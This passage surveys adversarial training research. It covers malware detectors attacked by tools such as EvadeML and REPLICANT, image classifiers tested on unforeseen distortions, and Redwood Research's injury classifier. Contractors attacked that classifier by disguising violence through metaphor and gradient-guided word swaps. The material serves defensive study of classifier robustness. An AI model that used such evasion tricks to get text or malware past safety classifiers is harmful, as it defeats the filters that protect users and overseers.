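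Tong and colleagues attacked the detector, added the resulting examples to the training data, and retrained. They repeated this for several rounds, each time attacking the latest detector. They then ran EvadeML against each finished detector on 100 malicious test files and measured evasion robustness as the percentage of files for which the attack failed.

SL2013's evasion robustness was 16% before retraining, 62% after feature-space retraining and 96% after retraining on EvadeML itself. Feature-space retraining provided more than half of the possible improvement, but 38 of the 100 files could still evade detection.

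The feature-space attack could delete anything, including the script that made a file malicious. To prevent this, the researchers identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malicious function. SL2013 has eight, including the path to a script that runs when the PDF opens. They added one condition to the attack:

$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for every conserved feature } i$$

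| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space attack | The same, with conserved features | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |

Training against the attack with the extra condition made SL2013 and its successor, Hidost, more robust, even though the condition gave the attacker fewer options. This is probably because the unrestricted attack produced impossible or harmless files that the training data still labelled malicious. The detector would then have learned from wrong labels, much as a text classifier does when a word swap changes the correct label. Training against a larger set of changes protects against a smaller one only if the labels remain correct and the model can learn the larger set.

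PDFRate, which uses a file's content and metadata, such as keyword counts, did not need this correction. Training on the plain feature-space attack protected it slightly better than training on EvadeML did. However, the version trained on the feature-space attack detected less ordinary malware when the researchers set it to raise very few false alarms.

A detector can't rely on conserved features alone. A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones.

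### Training on one real attack and meeting another

In the 2019 final version of their paper, Tong and colleagues tested the retrained detectors on five more attacks. Retraining on EvadeML had looked at least as good for SL2013 and Hidost, but it often gave no protection against these attacks. EvadeML-trained detectors had 0% evasion robustness in most cases against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to add misleading features. Detectors trained on the feature-space attack with conserved features stayed at 100%.

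The MalGAN test may favour feature-space training, because the researchers changed only the features and didn't build actual PDFs. But attacks that did produce files gave similar results. One exploited a bug in a reimplementation of PDFRate by writing keywords such as "JavaScript" as numerical character codes, which PDF readers decode but the detector missed. The EvadeML-trained PDFRate caught 30% of these files, while the feature-space version caught all of them. Most files from Mimicry+, an attack that makes a malicious PDF resemble a harmless one, also evaded the EvadeML-trained version.

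A third attack hid malicious scripts inside harmless PDFs and defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors. It also revealed that SL2013 and Hidost can miss a script on an unusual structural path because they only check for common ones. Feature-space training couldn't fully fix this flaw.

These results suggest that AIMED's 95.24% may not hold against other attacks, since a detector can do well against the realistic attack it trained on and fail against the next one. But the comparison between the two training methods was not entirely fair. Because EvadeML is slow, the researchers started it from only 40 malicious files. They describe no such limit for the feature-space attack, which probably started from all 5,586 malicious training files. That variety may explain some of the broader protection from training on the feature-space attack.

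### Cases where retraining lowered robustness

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, ran similar experiments on Android malware with two feature-space attacks. One was the guided search of Tong and colleagues. The other, which is close to fuzzing, set randomly chosen features to their highest or lowest value until the detector made a mistake. The study therefore also compares random changes with a more careful search.

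The realistic attacks changed the apps themselves. Some hid suspicious code, encrypted text or relabelled the app's permission requests, and others moved code to different parts of the app. The table gives the percentage of altered apps that each detector caught, out of 100, by the method of retraining:

| Detector | Realistic attack | None | Random changes | Guided search | Same realistic attack |
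|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Hidden code | 65% | 69% | 80% | 90% |
| Drebin | Encrypted text | 80% | 85% | 78% | 92% |
| Drebin | All permissions | 42% | 55% | 53% | 88% |
| Drebin | Some permissions | 47% | 53% | 59% | 84% |
| Drebin-DNN | Hidden code | 77% | 78% | 74% | 80% |
| Drebin-DNN | Encrypted text | 84% | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| Drebin-DNN | All permissions | 61% | 62% | 50% | 88% |
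| Drebin-DNN | Some permissions | 59% | 63% | 51% | 81% |
| MaMaDroid | Code moved at random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid | Code moved using statistics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

For Drebin-DNN, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, retraining with the guided search lowered detection of the two permission attacks by 11 and 8 points. Berger and colleagues suggest that training on unrealistic data biased the detector. With only 100 test apps, either drop could be partly due to chance, but the retraining showed no benefit against either attack.

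The guided search did no better overall than random changes, which gave better results in five of the eight Drebin and Drebin-DNN comparisons. Neither method helped MaMaDroid, whose features describe how control passes between parts of an app. The realistic attacks shift whole groups of these features together, while both feature-space attacks alter them one by one, so a more careful search doesn't help much if it still explores changes that no attacker will make.

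Training on one real attack sometimes helped against another. Drebin's detection of the permission attack rose by 33 points after training on hidden code. But Drebin-DNN's detection of the same attack fell by 7 points after training on hidden code or encrypted text. Training on permission attacks had no such drawback and improved detection of hidden code by 10 points. These results suggest that the damage Tong and colleagues found is not inevitable, but a developer can't assume that training on one realistic attack will protect against others.

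### Newer malware studies

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) compared PGD with MalGuise, a recent attack on Windows programs. MalGuise redirects some of a program's internal calls through added code that includes instructions with no effect. Their detector adapts to new malware every month using a small number of labelled files. It converts each program into an image, so PGD can change the pixels directly.

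Without adversarial training, PGD always fooled the detector and MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time. The best PGD training cut the success rate of a strong PGD attack to 12.1%. But MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six PGD-trained versions, so PGD training gave no consistent protection against it.

Retraining a detector on files made with MalGuise cut the attack's success rate to 5.1%, with almost no loss in detecting ordinary malware. The researchers made these files against the old detector, then ran MalGuise directly against the retrained one. The fixed batch of files therefore helped against a new run of the attack, unlike the fixed batch of PGD images in the experiment by Ghamizi and colleagues. PGD still succeeded every time against the retrained detector, but this matters less in practice because an attacker can't freely choose the pixels of a working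 program.

More realistic training examples were not always better. When Li and colleagues also replaced older malware in the training set with MalGuise versions, the attack's success rate fell further, to 3.2%, but the detector caught only 31.3% of ordinary malware, down from 70.3% originally. Each monthly update also took 18.4 hours instead of about 15 minutes.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, came closer to isolating the effect of a better search. They gave two attacks on Android malware the same collection of code fragments, taken from harmless apps, to insert into malicious ones. APG greedily picks the fragments that most reduce the malware score. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn which combinations work. The researchers trained seven detectors against each attack for 15 rounds and then attacked them with full access.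 The average attack success rates were:

| Trained against | Attacked by REPLICANT | Attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, detectors trained against REPLICANT resisted even APG better than detectors trained against APG itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety. APG tends to choose the same few fragments, while REPLICANT produces many different combinations as it learns. The result supports training on a harder attack, but it doesn't show whether the benefit came from the stronger search or the more varied examples. Training against REPLICANT also reduced performance on ordinary apps slightly more in the first month.

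Robustness also faded when the detectors were updated on ordinary new apps. Over three years, attackers that had learned their methods before the adversarial training succeeded 0.1% of the time against detectors that received no updates, but 19.4% of the time against detectors updated monthly. Adding new adversarial examples to each update kept the rate at 0.6%. An attacker that had learned from the current detectors would probably do better, since REPLICANT reached 9.9% when it could learn from the hardened detectors.

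The most direct test of durability gave the attacker new code fragments. McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors using half of the fragments, then gave the attacker the rest in stages. With only the original half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on REPLICANT and 49.5% against those trained on APG. With the full collection, those rates rose to 91.3% and 96.1%. Training on the harder attack was better at every stage, but its lead shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5, even though the new fragments were of the same general kind.

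Some researchers are trying to avoid this dependence on the training attack. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on monotonic detectors, whose malware score can't fall when an attacker adds features. Such a detector would resist inserted code even if it had never seen the fragments, but it would need other protection against attacks that remove or hide features.

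## Images: strong training tested on unfamiliar distortions

Training on a many-step attack protects an image classifier against small changes to each pixel. An attacker who isn't limited to such changes might warp the picture, shift its colours or add artificial snow. Researchers test how much of the protection remains by training a network against one type of distortion and attacking it with others.

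### Three ways to measure a change

The pixel limit in the earlier image experiments is an L∞ limit, which caps how much any single pixel value can change. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

In an image with 10,000 pixel values, changing every value by 1 gives an L∞ size of 1, an L2 size of 100 and an L1 size of 10,000. Changing only 100 of the values, by 100 each, gives the same L1 size, but an L2 size of 1,000 and an L∞ size of 100. Training with an L∞ limit of 8 never includes an attack that changes a pixel value by 100.

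Some distortions look minor to a person but are large by all three measures. Moving a picture one pixel to the left leaves it looking the same but can greatly change pixel values along every edge. A warmer tint shifts nearly every pixel in the same direction.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one type of attack. They then tested each network against many attacks, including L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, warping, fog and snow. Every attack searched for the most damaging version of its distortion.

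Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks, because some distortions are harder to resist than others. The researchers therefore tested each attack at six sizes ε<sub>1</sub> to ε<sub>6</sub> and divided by what specialised training could achieve:

$$\text{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(\varepsilon_k)}$$

UAR stands for unforeseen attack robustness. Acc is the network's accuracy under an attack of a given size, and ATA is the best accuracy the researchers reached by training against the same attack at that size. Networks trained against warping scored between 22.5% and 85.9% on it, depending on the size of the attack, while those trained against fog never scored below 64.7% on fog. A network that averaged 50% accuracy against each attack would get a UAR of 75 for warping and 67 for fog.

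Training against L∞ attacks could lower robustness to L1 attacks. Harder training against warping also had a cost, as the first three rows of this table show:

| Trained against | UAR, L∞ attack | UAR, warping |
|---|---|---|
| Warping, size 2 | 37 | 68 |
| Warping, size 4 | 36 | 81 |
| Warping, size 8 | 31 | 91 |
| L∞, size 4, and warping, size 2 | 68 | 63 |
| L∞, size 8, and warping, size 4 | 35 | 65 |
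| L∞, size 16, and warping, size 8 | 69 | 43 |

Training with larger warps raised the score against warping by 23 points and lowered the score against L∞ attacks by 6. Training against both attacks at once did not reliably give the benefits of both, and no jointly trained network resisted warping as well as the networks trained against warping alone.

Joint training on L∞ and L1 attacks gave even worse results. At the largest sizes, a network trained only against L1 attacks scored 87 against L1 and 59 against L∞. Adding L∞ attacks to its training cut those scores to 62 and 44, so the network became worse even at resisting L∞ attacks.

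### How the range of sizes can reverse a conclusion

In the same experiments, a network trained against L2 attacks appeared to resist small warps, but tests with larger warps showed that little of its robustness had carried over. A study that tested only small warps would have reported successful transfer.

The ranking of two networks can depend on which attack sizes are tested. Suppose network P scores 80%, 76%, 70%, 40%, 15% and 2% as an attack grows through six sizes, and network Q scores 70%, 68%, 65%, 58%, 45% and 30%. P has the higher average over the three smallest sizes (75% to 68%), but Q has the higher average over all six (56% to 47%). Both averages are correct, so the tested sizes should match those a real attacker could use.

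### Augmentation against adversarial training

The expanded 2023 version of the paper added eighteen new attacks and a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, which uses eight attacks that defenders may not train on. Each attack is a function that turns an image *x* and a list of adjustable numbers δ into a distorted image *A*(*x*, δ). PGD searches over δ instead of the pixels. In the snow attack, for example, δ sets the intensity of individual snowflakes. The Wood attack overlays rings like those in a tree trunk and bends them until the classifier makes a mistake.

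The benchmark allows a direct comparison with surface-level augmentation. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another, and AugMix blends several simple edits of the same image. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s, a standard medium-sized design:

| Training | Clean images | Average over the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 1.8% |
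| CutMix | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| L∞ attack, size 2 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L∞ attack, size 8 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| L2 attack, size 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L2 attack, size 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |

Strong adversarial training did best against unfamiliar distortions, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about 20 points. Mild adversarial training was hardly better than CutMix, which improved clean accuracy. The choice of augmentation also mattered, since the AugMix combination gave almost no protection.

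Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline. Its lead over L∞ training comes entirely from one attack, which alters images in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The L2-trained network scored 39.7% against this attack, and the L∞-trained network scored 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the L2 network averaged 10.2% and the L∞ network 10.4%. CutMix scored higher than both against warping, with 17.9% to their 12%.

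The averages also make all these networks look more robust than they are. None of the ResNet-50s for which the paper lists individual attacks scored above 0.7% against Kaleidoscope, an attack that overlays coloured polygons. An attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would defeat these ResNet-50s almost every time.

Some large modern networks without adversarial training did better than adversarially trained ones. DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, averaged 27.7% on the unforeseen attacks and 86.1% on clean images. The best adversarially trained network among the paper's main results averaged 25.8% and 76.8%, respectively. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0% accuracy under an L∞ attack but averaged 19.2% on the unforeseen ones, so neither a high nor a low score against L∞ attacks reliably predicts performance on unforeseen attacks. These networks differ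 in size, training data and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of omitting adversarial training.

Training on broader attacks also helped. Perceptual adversarial training limits the attack by an estimate of how different two images look to a person, which allows many kinds of distortion. On 100 ImageNet classes, it averaged 26.2% against the eight attacks, compared with 22.6% for the best L2 or L∞ training. Adding a penalty on how much the network's internal features vary under attack raised the average to 29.5%. The researchers also report an increase from 21.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 for a method that learns to generate several types of perturbation. That gain is doubtful, because ordinary L2 training scores 45.8% on the same benchmark in another of the paper's tables.

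### Real snow and rain

Natural corruptions, such as bad weather, are a different test from attacks because nobody searches for the most damaging ones. AugMix did little against the eight attacks but has made large gains on standard collections of corrupted images. However, Ghamizi and colleagues found that much of an apparent gain on corruptions can come from longer training alone.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested several kinds of training on traffic signs in snow and rain. Besides AugMix and PGD on the pixels, they used a generator that had learned to add realistic weather to a clean image. A list of numbers *z* controls what the weather looks like. They chose *z* at random, picked the most damaging of ten random choices, or searched for a damaging *z* with ten gradient steps.

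This makes an unusually clean comparison of variation with search, because the random and searched versions use the same generator. The table gives accuracy in the heaviest weather, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Below 70% | 57.9% |
| PGD on pixels | Below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | About 55% | 29.7% |
| Generated weather, random | 76.1% | 59.2% |
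| Generated weather, worst of ten | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Generated weather, gradient search | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Training on the right type of distortion mattered more than searching hard for the worst case. Pixel-level PGD training gave no protection against rain, and AugMix did much worse than ordinary training. AugMix may have done badly partly because the researchers left out the loss term that normally makes its networks give consistent answers across edited copies of an image.

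Training on random snow worked as well as training on snow chosen by gradient search. For rain, both methods did best when trained on milder weather, where gradient search reached 70.2% accuracy and random choice reached 66.1%, a statistically significant difference. The paper's summary that random weather loses no significant accuracy therefore holds for snow but not for rain. Starting the gradient search from a random or worst-of-ten choice helped little.

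Training on milder weather also gave better results in the heaviest rain, by about 7 points for both random and searched weather. For snow, training on more extreme weather gave better results, by 2 or 3 points. More extreme training examples are not always more useful, even when the test is extreme.

The range of severities tested again affected the conclusion. In light snow (level 2 of 5), pixel-level PGD training scored 96.6% and the best hybrid 97.2%, so the methods would have looked nearly equal in a test limited to light snow. The test weather also came from a fixed collection of images. Testing against an attacker who could adjust each snowflake might show a clearer difference between random and searched training.

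Developers who want protection against both weather distortions and attacks can combine the methods. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes RobustAugMix, which penalizes a network for giving different answers to a clean image, an AugMix version and a PGD version. On X-ray images, the combination stayed robust to noise and attacks and improved accuracy on clean images, but it was less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone.

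### Why protection against one type can cost another

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, offer a mathematical reason for such trade-offs. A classifier has to respond to some changes in the image, or it couldn't tell the classes apart. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and *u* a direction that matters for the task. They require

$$\langle g, u \rangle \ge C$$

for some positive *C*. The shortest gradient that satisfies this has length *C*/‖*u*‖. If the network must also ignore small colour changes, *g* has to be at right angles to every colour direction. Its length must then be at least *C* divided by the distance from *u* to the space of colour directions, which is smaller than ‖*u*‖ when *u* lies partly in that space.

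In two dimensions, suppose colour changes run along the horizontal axis, *u* = (3, 4) and *C* = 20. The length of *u* is 5, so the shortest gradient has length 20/5 = 4. The distance from *u* to the horizontal axis is 4, so a network that ignores colour needs a gradient of length 20/4 = 5. With this longer gradient, a small pixel attack can raise the loss by 25% more.

The argument describes only very small changes and doesn't formally cover L∞ limits, but the experiments are consistent with it. Xie and colleagues used several published methods to train networks jointly on pixel and colour attacks on CIFAR-100. RAMP scored 25.5% against an L∞ attack and 2.9% against a colour attack, while MNG scored 4.7% and 30.3%.

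Their own method first groups the known attacks by frequency pattern, since pixel attacks mostly add fine detail while colour attacks change broad areas. A small classifier then predicts which group an image's attack belongs to, and a part of the network that specialises in that group processes the image. The method scored 13.6% against the L∞ attack and 37.4% against the colour attack, a better balance, though still 12 points below RAMP on L∞. The method learned its groups from known attacks, and these scores don't show what happens when an image with an unfamiliar attack is sent to the wrong specialist.

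### New attacks that arrive one after another

A developer can also wait for a new attack to appear and then retrain. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, simulated this on CIFAR-10. They trained a network against L2 attacks for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs each on warping, L∞ attacks and recolouring. Each stage made fresh attacks against the current network. The last column counts an image as correct only if all four attacks fail on it:

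| Latest training attack | L2 | Warping | L∞ | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| L∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Recolouring | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

The network learned to resist warping, then lost nearly all of that resistance. Its robustness to L2 attacks fell by 24 points while it trained against warping, but came back when it trained against L∞ attacks, which are more closely related to L2. After four rounds of training on strong attacks, the network still failed on more than 97% of images when the attacker could choose which attack to use.

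Other researchers have found the same forgetting. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), fine-tuning on individual attacks lowered the sum of a network's robust accuracies. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that defences against earlier attacks weakened as training continued on new ones.

The obvious remedy is to keep training on old attacks, which Dai and colleagues tried in two ways. The first runs every known attack on each image and trains on the most damaging result. It reached 36.0% accuracy against all four attacks, but the last stage alone took 8.5 hours. The second picks one known attack for each batch of images, favouring the attacks that the network handles worst. It took 2.3 hours and reached 29.4%.

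### A penalty on how far the outputs move

Dai and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss. Let *h*(*x*) be the network's logits, the raw scores for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The penalty is

$$R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

where *C*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the set of altered images that the current training attack allows, and *m* is the number of images. Suppose a clean image gets the logits (4, 1, 0) and the attack can move them as far as (2, 2, 1). The distance is √(4 + 1 + 1), or about 2.4. The training program multiplies the average distance by a chosen strength λ and adds it to the ordinary loss. A network that gave every image the same logits would have no penalty, but it would classify badly, so the ordinary loss prevents that solution.

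If two attacks each move the logits only slightly, the loss under each stays close to the loss on clean images, so the two losses also stay close to each other. Dai and colleagues prove a bound of this form. The bound limits the gap between the losses only when both attacks move the logits little, but the penalty directly reduces that movement only for the attack used in training. Whether the logits also move less under other attacks has to be tested experimentally.

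In these experiments, adding the penalty during the first stage, with λ set to 1, raised accuracy against warping from 2.1% to 48.2%, although the network had trained only against L2 attacks. Accuracy against all four attacks rose from 1.2% to 31.3%. The researchers tested warping only with a 20-step gradient search, so the 48.2% figure might be lower under a stronger or gradient-free attack.

The penalty also slowed forgetting. When the network trained on warping alone, accuracy against L2 attacks fell by 7.6 points with the penalty and 24 without it. When the network moved on to L∞ attacks, accuracy against warping fell by 14 points instead of 43. That accuracy had still dropped from 61.5% to 25.8% by the end of the sequence, so the penalty works much better when training also includes old attacks.

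Combined with the faster way of replaying old attacks, the penalty raised final accuracy against all four from 29.4% to 34.9%, the 5.48-point gain the paper highlights. This is slightly below the 36.0% from training on the most damaging attack without a penalty. The penalty mainly saves time, since its last stage took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. Training from scratch on all four attacks at once reached 37.4% but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole penalised sequence. Training from scratch also did better than the sequence on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

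The penalised network had most of its final robustness after the first stage. It scored 31.3% against all four attacks before it was trained on three of them, and three rounds of fine-tuning then added less than 4 points.

Dai and colleagues also replaced the search inside the penalty with random noise, which takes less computation, while keeping adversarial training for the main loss. They tested networks trained on a single attack against twelve kinds of attack. For networks trained against L∞ attacks, the searched penalty raised average accuracy from 48.7% to 50.0%, and the penalty with Gaussian noise raised it to 52.1%. The results for L2 training were similar.

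The noise lowered accuracy against the L∞ attack itself from 51.0% to 46.1%, while the searched penalty left it unchanged. The difference was more serious during fine-tuning. Across 144 pairs of an old and a new attack on ImageNette, the searched penalty usually raised accuracy against both attacks together, by as much as 8.7 points, while uniform random noise lowered it for many pairs.

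## The injury classifier: durability measured by attackers' time

The image and malware experiments measured robustness as the share of inputs on which an attack fails. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, also measured how long each successful attack took. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the lab trained a text classifier on mistakes that people had found, then paid people to find new ones and timed their searches.

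### Filtering injuries out of stories

A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The classifier had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to any character. The researchers used injuries as a stand-in for the catastrophic mistakes that more powerful AI systems might make, so they wanted a failure rate as close to zero as possible.

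Attackers could write any text, without having to stay close to an original. An adversarial example here is any passage that adds an injury and still gets past the classifier. Only a person could reliably check for the injury, which made automatic attacks hard to use. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explained that a program can lower the classifier's score by changing words but can't detect whether the injury is still there. If Redwood had had a model that could, it would have used that model as the classifier.

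The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT. Its first training set held 166,210 human-labelled passages. The classifier gave a passage a score between 0 and 1, and the filter rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold. The story model then produced new sentences until one passed.

A very low threshold catches more injuries but also rejects more harmless sentences, which could make the stories worse. To check this, the researchers asked people to compare sentences from the filtered and unfiltered systems:

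$$Q = P(\text{filtered sentence preferred}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{no preference})$$

A *Q* of 50% means the filter does not reduce quality. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for *Q* stayed above 48%. At the resulting thresholds, a sentence passed only if the classifier put the chance of an injury below about 0.2%. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet *Q* stayed above 49%. A filter this strict barely affects quality because a story can continue in so many acceptable ways. Ziegler expected quality to fall more on tasks with fewer good answers.

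### Where the training examples came from

Redwood collected adversarial examples in three rounds and, after each round, trained a new classifier on everything gathered so far. The paper calls this adversarial training, although it is repeated adversarial retraining.

| Source | Passages for training | Labelled injurious | Role of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | Writers see its score |
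| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | Filters finished paraphrases |
| Rewrites with a tool | 4,904 | 62% | Guides the choice of words |

For the handwritten examples, contractors typed passages into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if it scored below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. Since they could see how each change affected the classifier's score, they were searching for passages that would fool it, though slowly and with only its outputs to guide them.

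The researchers then used GPT-3, a large language model, to rewrite these examples with new names and details, aiming to keep the key events. GPT-3 had no information about the classifier, so the rewriting was surface-level variation. But the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which makes them fuzzed variants of examples found by a search. People judged most of these paraphrases harmless, so accepting them was usually correct.

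The tool-assisted rewrites came from the strongest search, in which contractors started with violent passages and tried to disguise the violence. The tool highlighted the tokens (words or parts of words) that most affected the classifier's score, as measured by the gradient. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements from another language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. TextFooler searches in a similar way, but here a person decided whether the meaning had stayed the same.

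In one example, an attacker started from a passage about searching through a hundred bodies, which scored 0.67. Fifteen minutes of edits, many suggested by the tool, lowered the score to 0.066. A clause the attacker added by hand raised it to 0.11, and further suggestions cut it to 0.0059.

At each step, the researchers removed one ordinary passage for every adversarial passage they added. This kept the number of training passages the same for all four classifiers, including the original, so extra data can't explain the differences between them.

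### Almost no change on ordinary stories

Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifiers on 100,033 new passages from ordinary use, 2,447 of which contained an injury. The original classifier missed two injuries. The version with handwritten examples missed three, and the two later versions missed two each.

An improvement would hardly show on a test with so few errors. With two misses in 2,447, the original classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, and even a perfect classifier would have had only two fewer misses. Some of the misses were also debatable. All four classifiers accepted a sentence about "remembering your past life", which counts as an injury only because it implies an earlier death. The final classifier caught the one clear injury the other three missed, but it accepted a remark that a character "didn't look so good".

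The classifiers also performed about equally well at looser thresholds, where they all missed more injuries, so the shortage of errors doesn't fully explain their similar performance. The attackers' passages were very different from ordinary continuations, so a classifier could improve on one kind without changing much on the other.

The ordinary passages were also less varied than Redwood had intended, because the researchers had accidentally sorted their stories alphabetically before selecting some for training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, most of the story model's training text came from about 4,300 stories about Alex Rider. Ziegler acknowledged that the test may therefore have covered only a narrow range of injuries.

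The researchers also estimated how often the whole system would fail. They gave each prompt a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of continuations that the classifier accepts. If it accepts 10%, the story model needs ten attempts on average, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. By this estimate, 0.003% of the filtered sentences contained an injury with the original classifier and 0.0022% with the final one, a difference well within the margin of error.

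At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone would have to read about 33,000 sentences of random output to expect one failure, but a contractor with the tool could produce one in 13 minutes.

### Minutes per successful attack

The researchers calculated the average attack time by dividing the total time spent by the number of successful attacks. In the main trial, they assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without saying which one it was. Other people then checked that the resulting passages really contained injuries. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

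| Attackers | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time in both cases. This is better evidence than a score on a fixed test set, because people attacked each finished classifier directly. The researchers also tested every classifier on the attacks made against the others. The final classifier resisted attacks made against earlier versions, while attacks made against it fooled those versions nearly as often as they fooled it. Most of its remaining weaknesses were therefore old ones that retraining had not fixed.

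The gain is small if attackers also get better tools. Finding a failure took 20 minutes by hand with the original classifier and 26 minutes using the tool with the final one, which is still about two failures per hour.

Two classifiers can also have the same average time but fail in different ways. Suppose an attacker's first successful attack on one classifier takes 170 minutes because they have to discover a trick, and nine more attacks using the same trick take 10 minutes each. Ten attacks on another classifier take 26 minutes each, and each needs a new idea. Both averages are 26 minutes, but the developer of the first classifier may be able to stop all ten attacks by training against a single trick.

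Redwood's contractors reused their tricks. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, describes two. One was to say that something must happen to prevent an injury, and then that it didn't. The other was to use metaphor, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood. Surge AI found that the best attackers were patient, understood AI and had a background in creative writing, so the measured times depend on who is attacking as well as on the classifier. The same problem affects any comparison between studies that count attackers' hours, including some later tests of language-model defences.

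The average also counts a mild injury the same as a severe one. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier for severity, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The attacks on the retrained classifiers seemed somewhat milder. The worst attack on the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final version only implied that someone's father had died. Nobody measured the time needed to find an equally severe failure, but it may therefore have more than doubled.

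### Redwood's second thoughts

In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". A month later he published a fuller reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his username (dmz, 2022). He wrote that Redwood's first blog post had been too positive and misleading about how much the project had achieved.

One reason was that the training examples were weak. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, which encouraged them to write borderline cases. In a typical one, a character who has just slit someone's throat says that a companion "made it look so damned easy yesterday", which only hints at an earlier injury. Many of the test attacks were also doubtful, because a miscommunication meant that labellers couldn't answer "unsure" and marked such passages as injuries instead. dmz thinks that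 rewarding contractors for the most severe failures would have produced better training examples.

Severe failures also remained. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and "he died instantly". The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict filter.

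The contractors could keep using the same tactics partly because Redwood updated the classifier only once while they were working with the tool. If Redwood had retrained the classifier after each of many small batches, dmz argues, the known tactics would have stopped working and the contractors would have had to look for new ones.

dmz suspects that the classifier mostly learned to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more robust to anything else. A follow-up analysis is consistent with this. Most of the tool-assisted rewrites in a separate validation set contained injuries, but at a threshold of 50% the classifier called more than 99% of the rewrites harmless, while at the strict threshold it missed very few. Retraining had raised their scores enough to trigger the filter, but not enough for the classifier to rate them as probably containing injuries. Recognizing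 signs of an attack could have that effect, but so could a small model's limited ability to learn from about 6,000 examples, which is dmz's explanation.

Commenters disagreed about what the remaining failures showed. Quintin Pope gave Thomas's passage to GPT-3, which missed the violence when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that another model's success was unsurprising, because he had written the passage to fool Redwood's classifier. He argued that the important question was how easily someone with the tool could find failures in whichever model they were attacking. Pope agreed that it would be interesting to attack GPT-3 with the step-by-step instructions, but nobody reported doing so.

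In another online discussion, Thomas agreed with a critic that the right comparison was with earlier projects in which people wrote examples to fool a model, such as Meta's Dynabench. He thought Redwood's classifier was substantially more robust than a Dynabench sentiment classifier, but this was only an impression from trying the latter.

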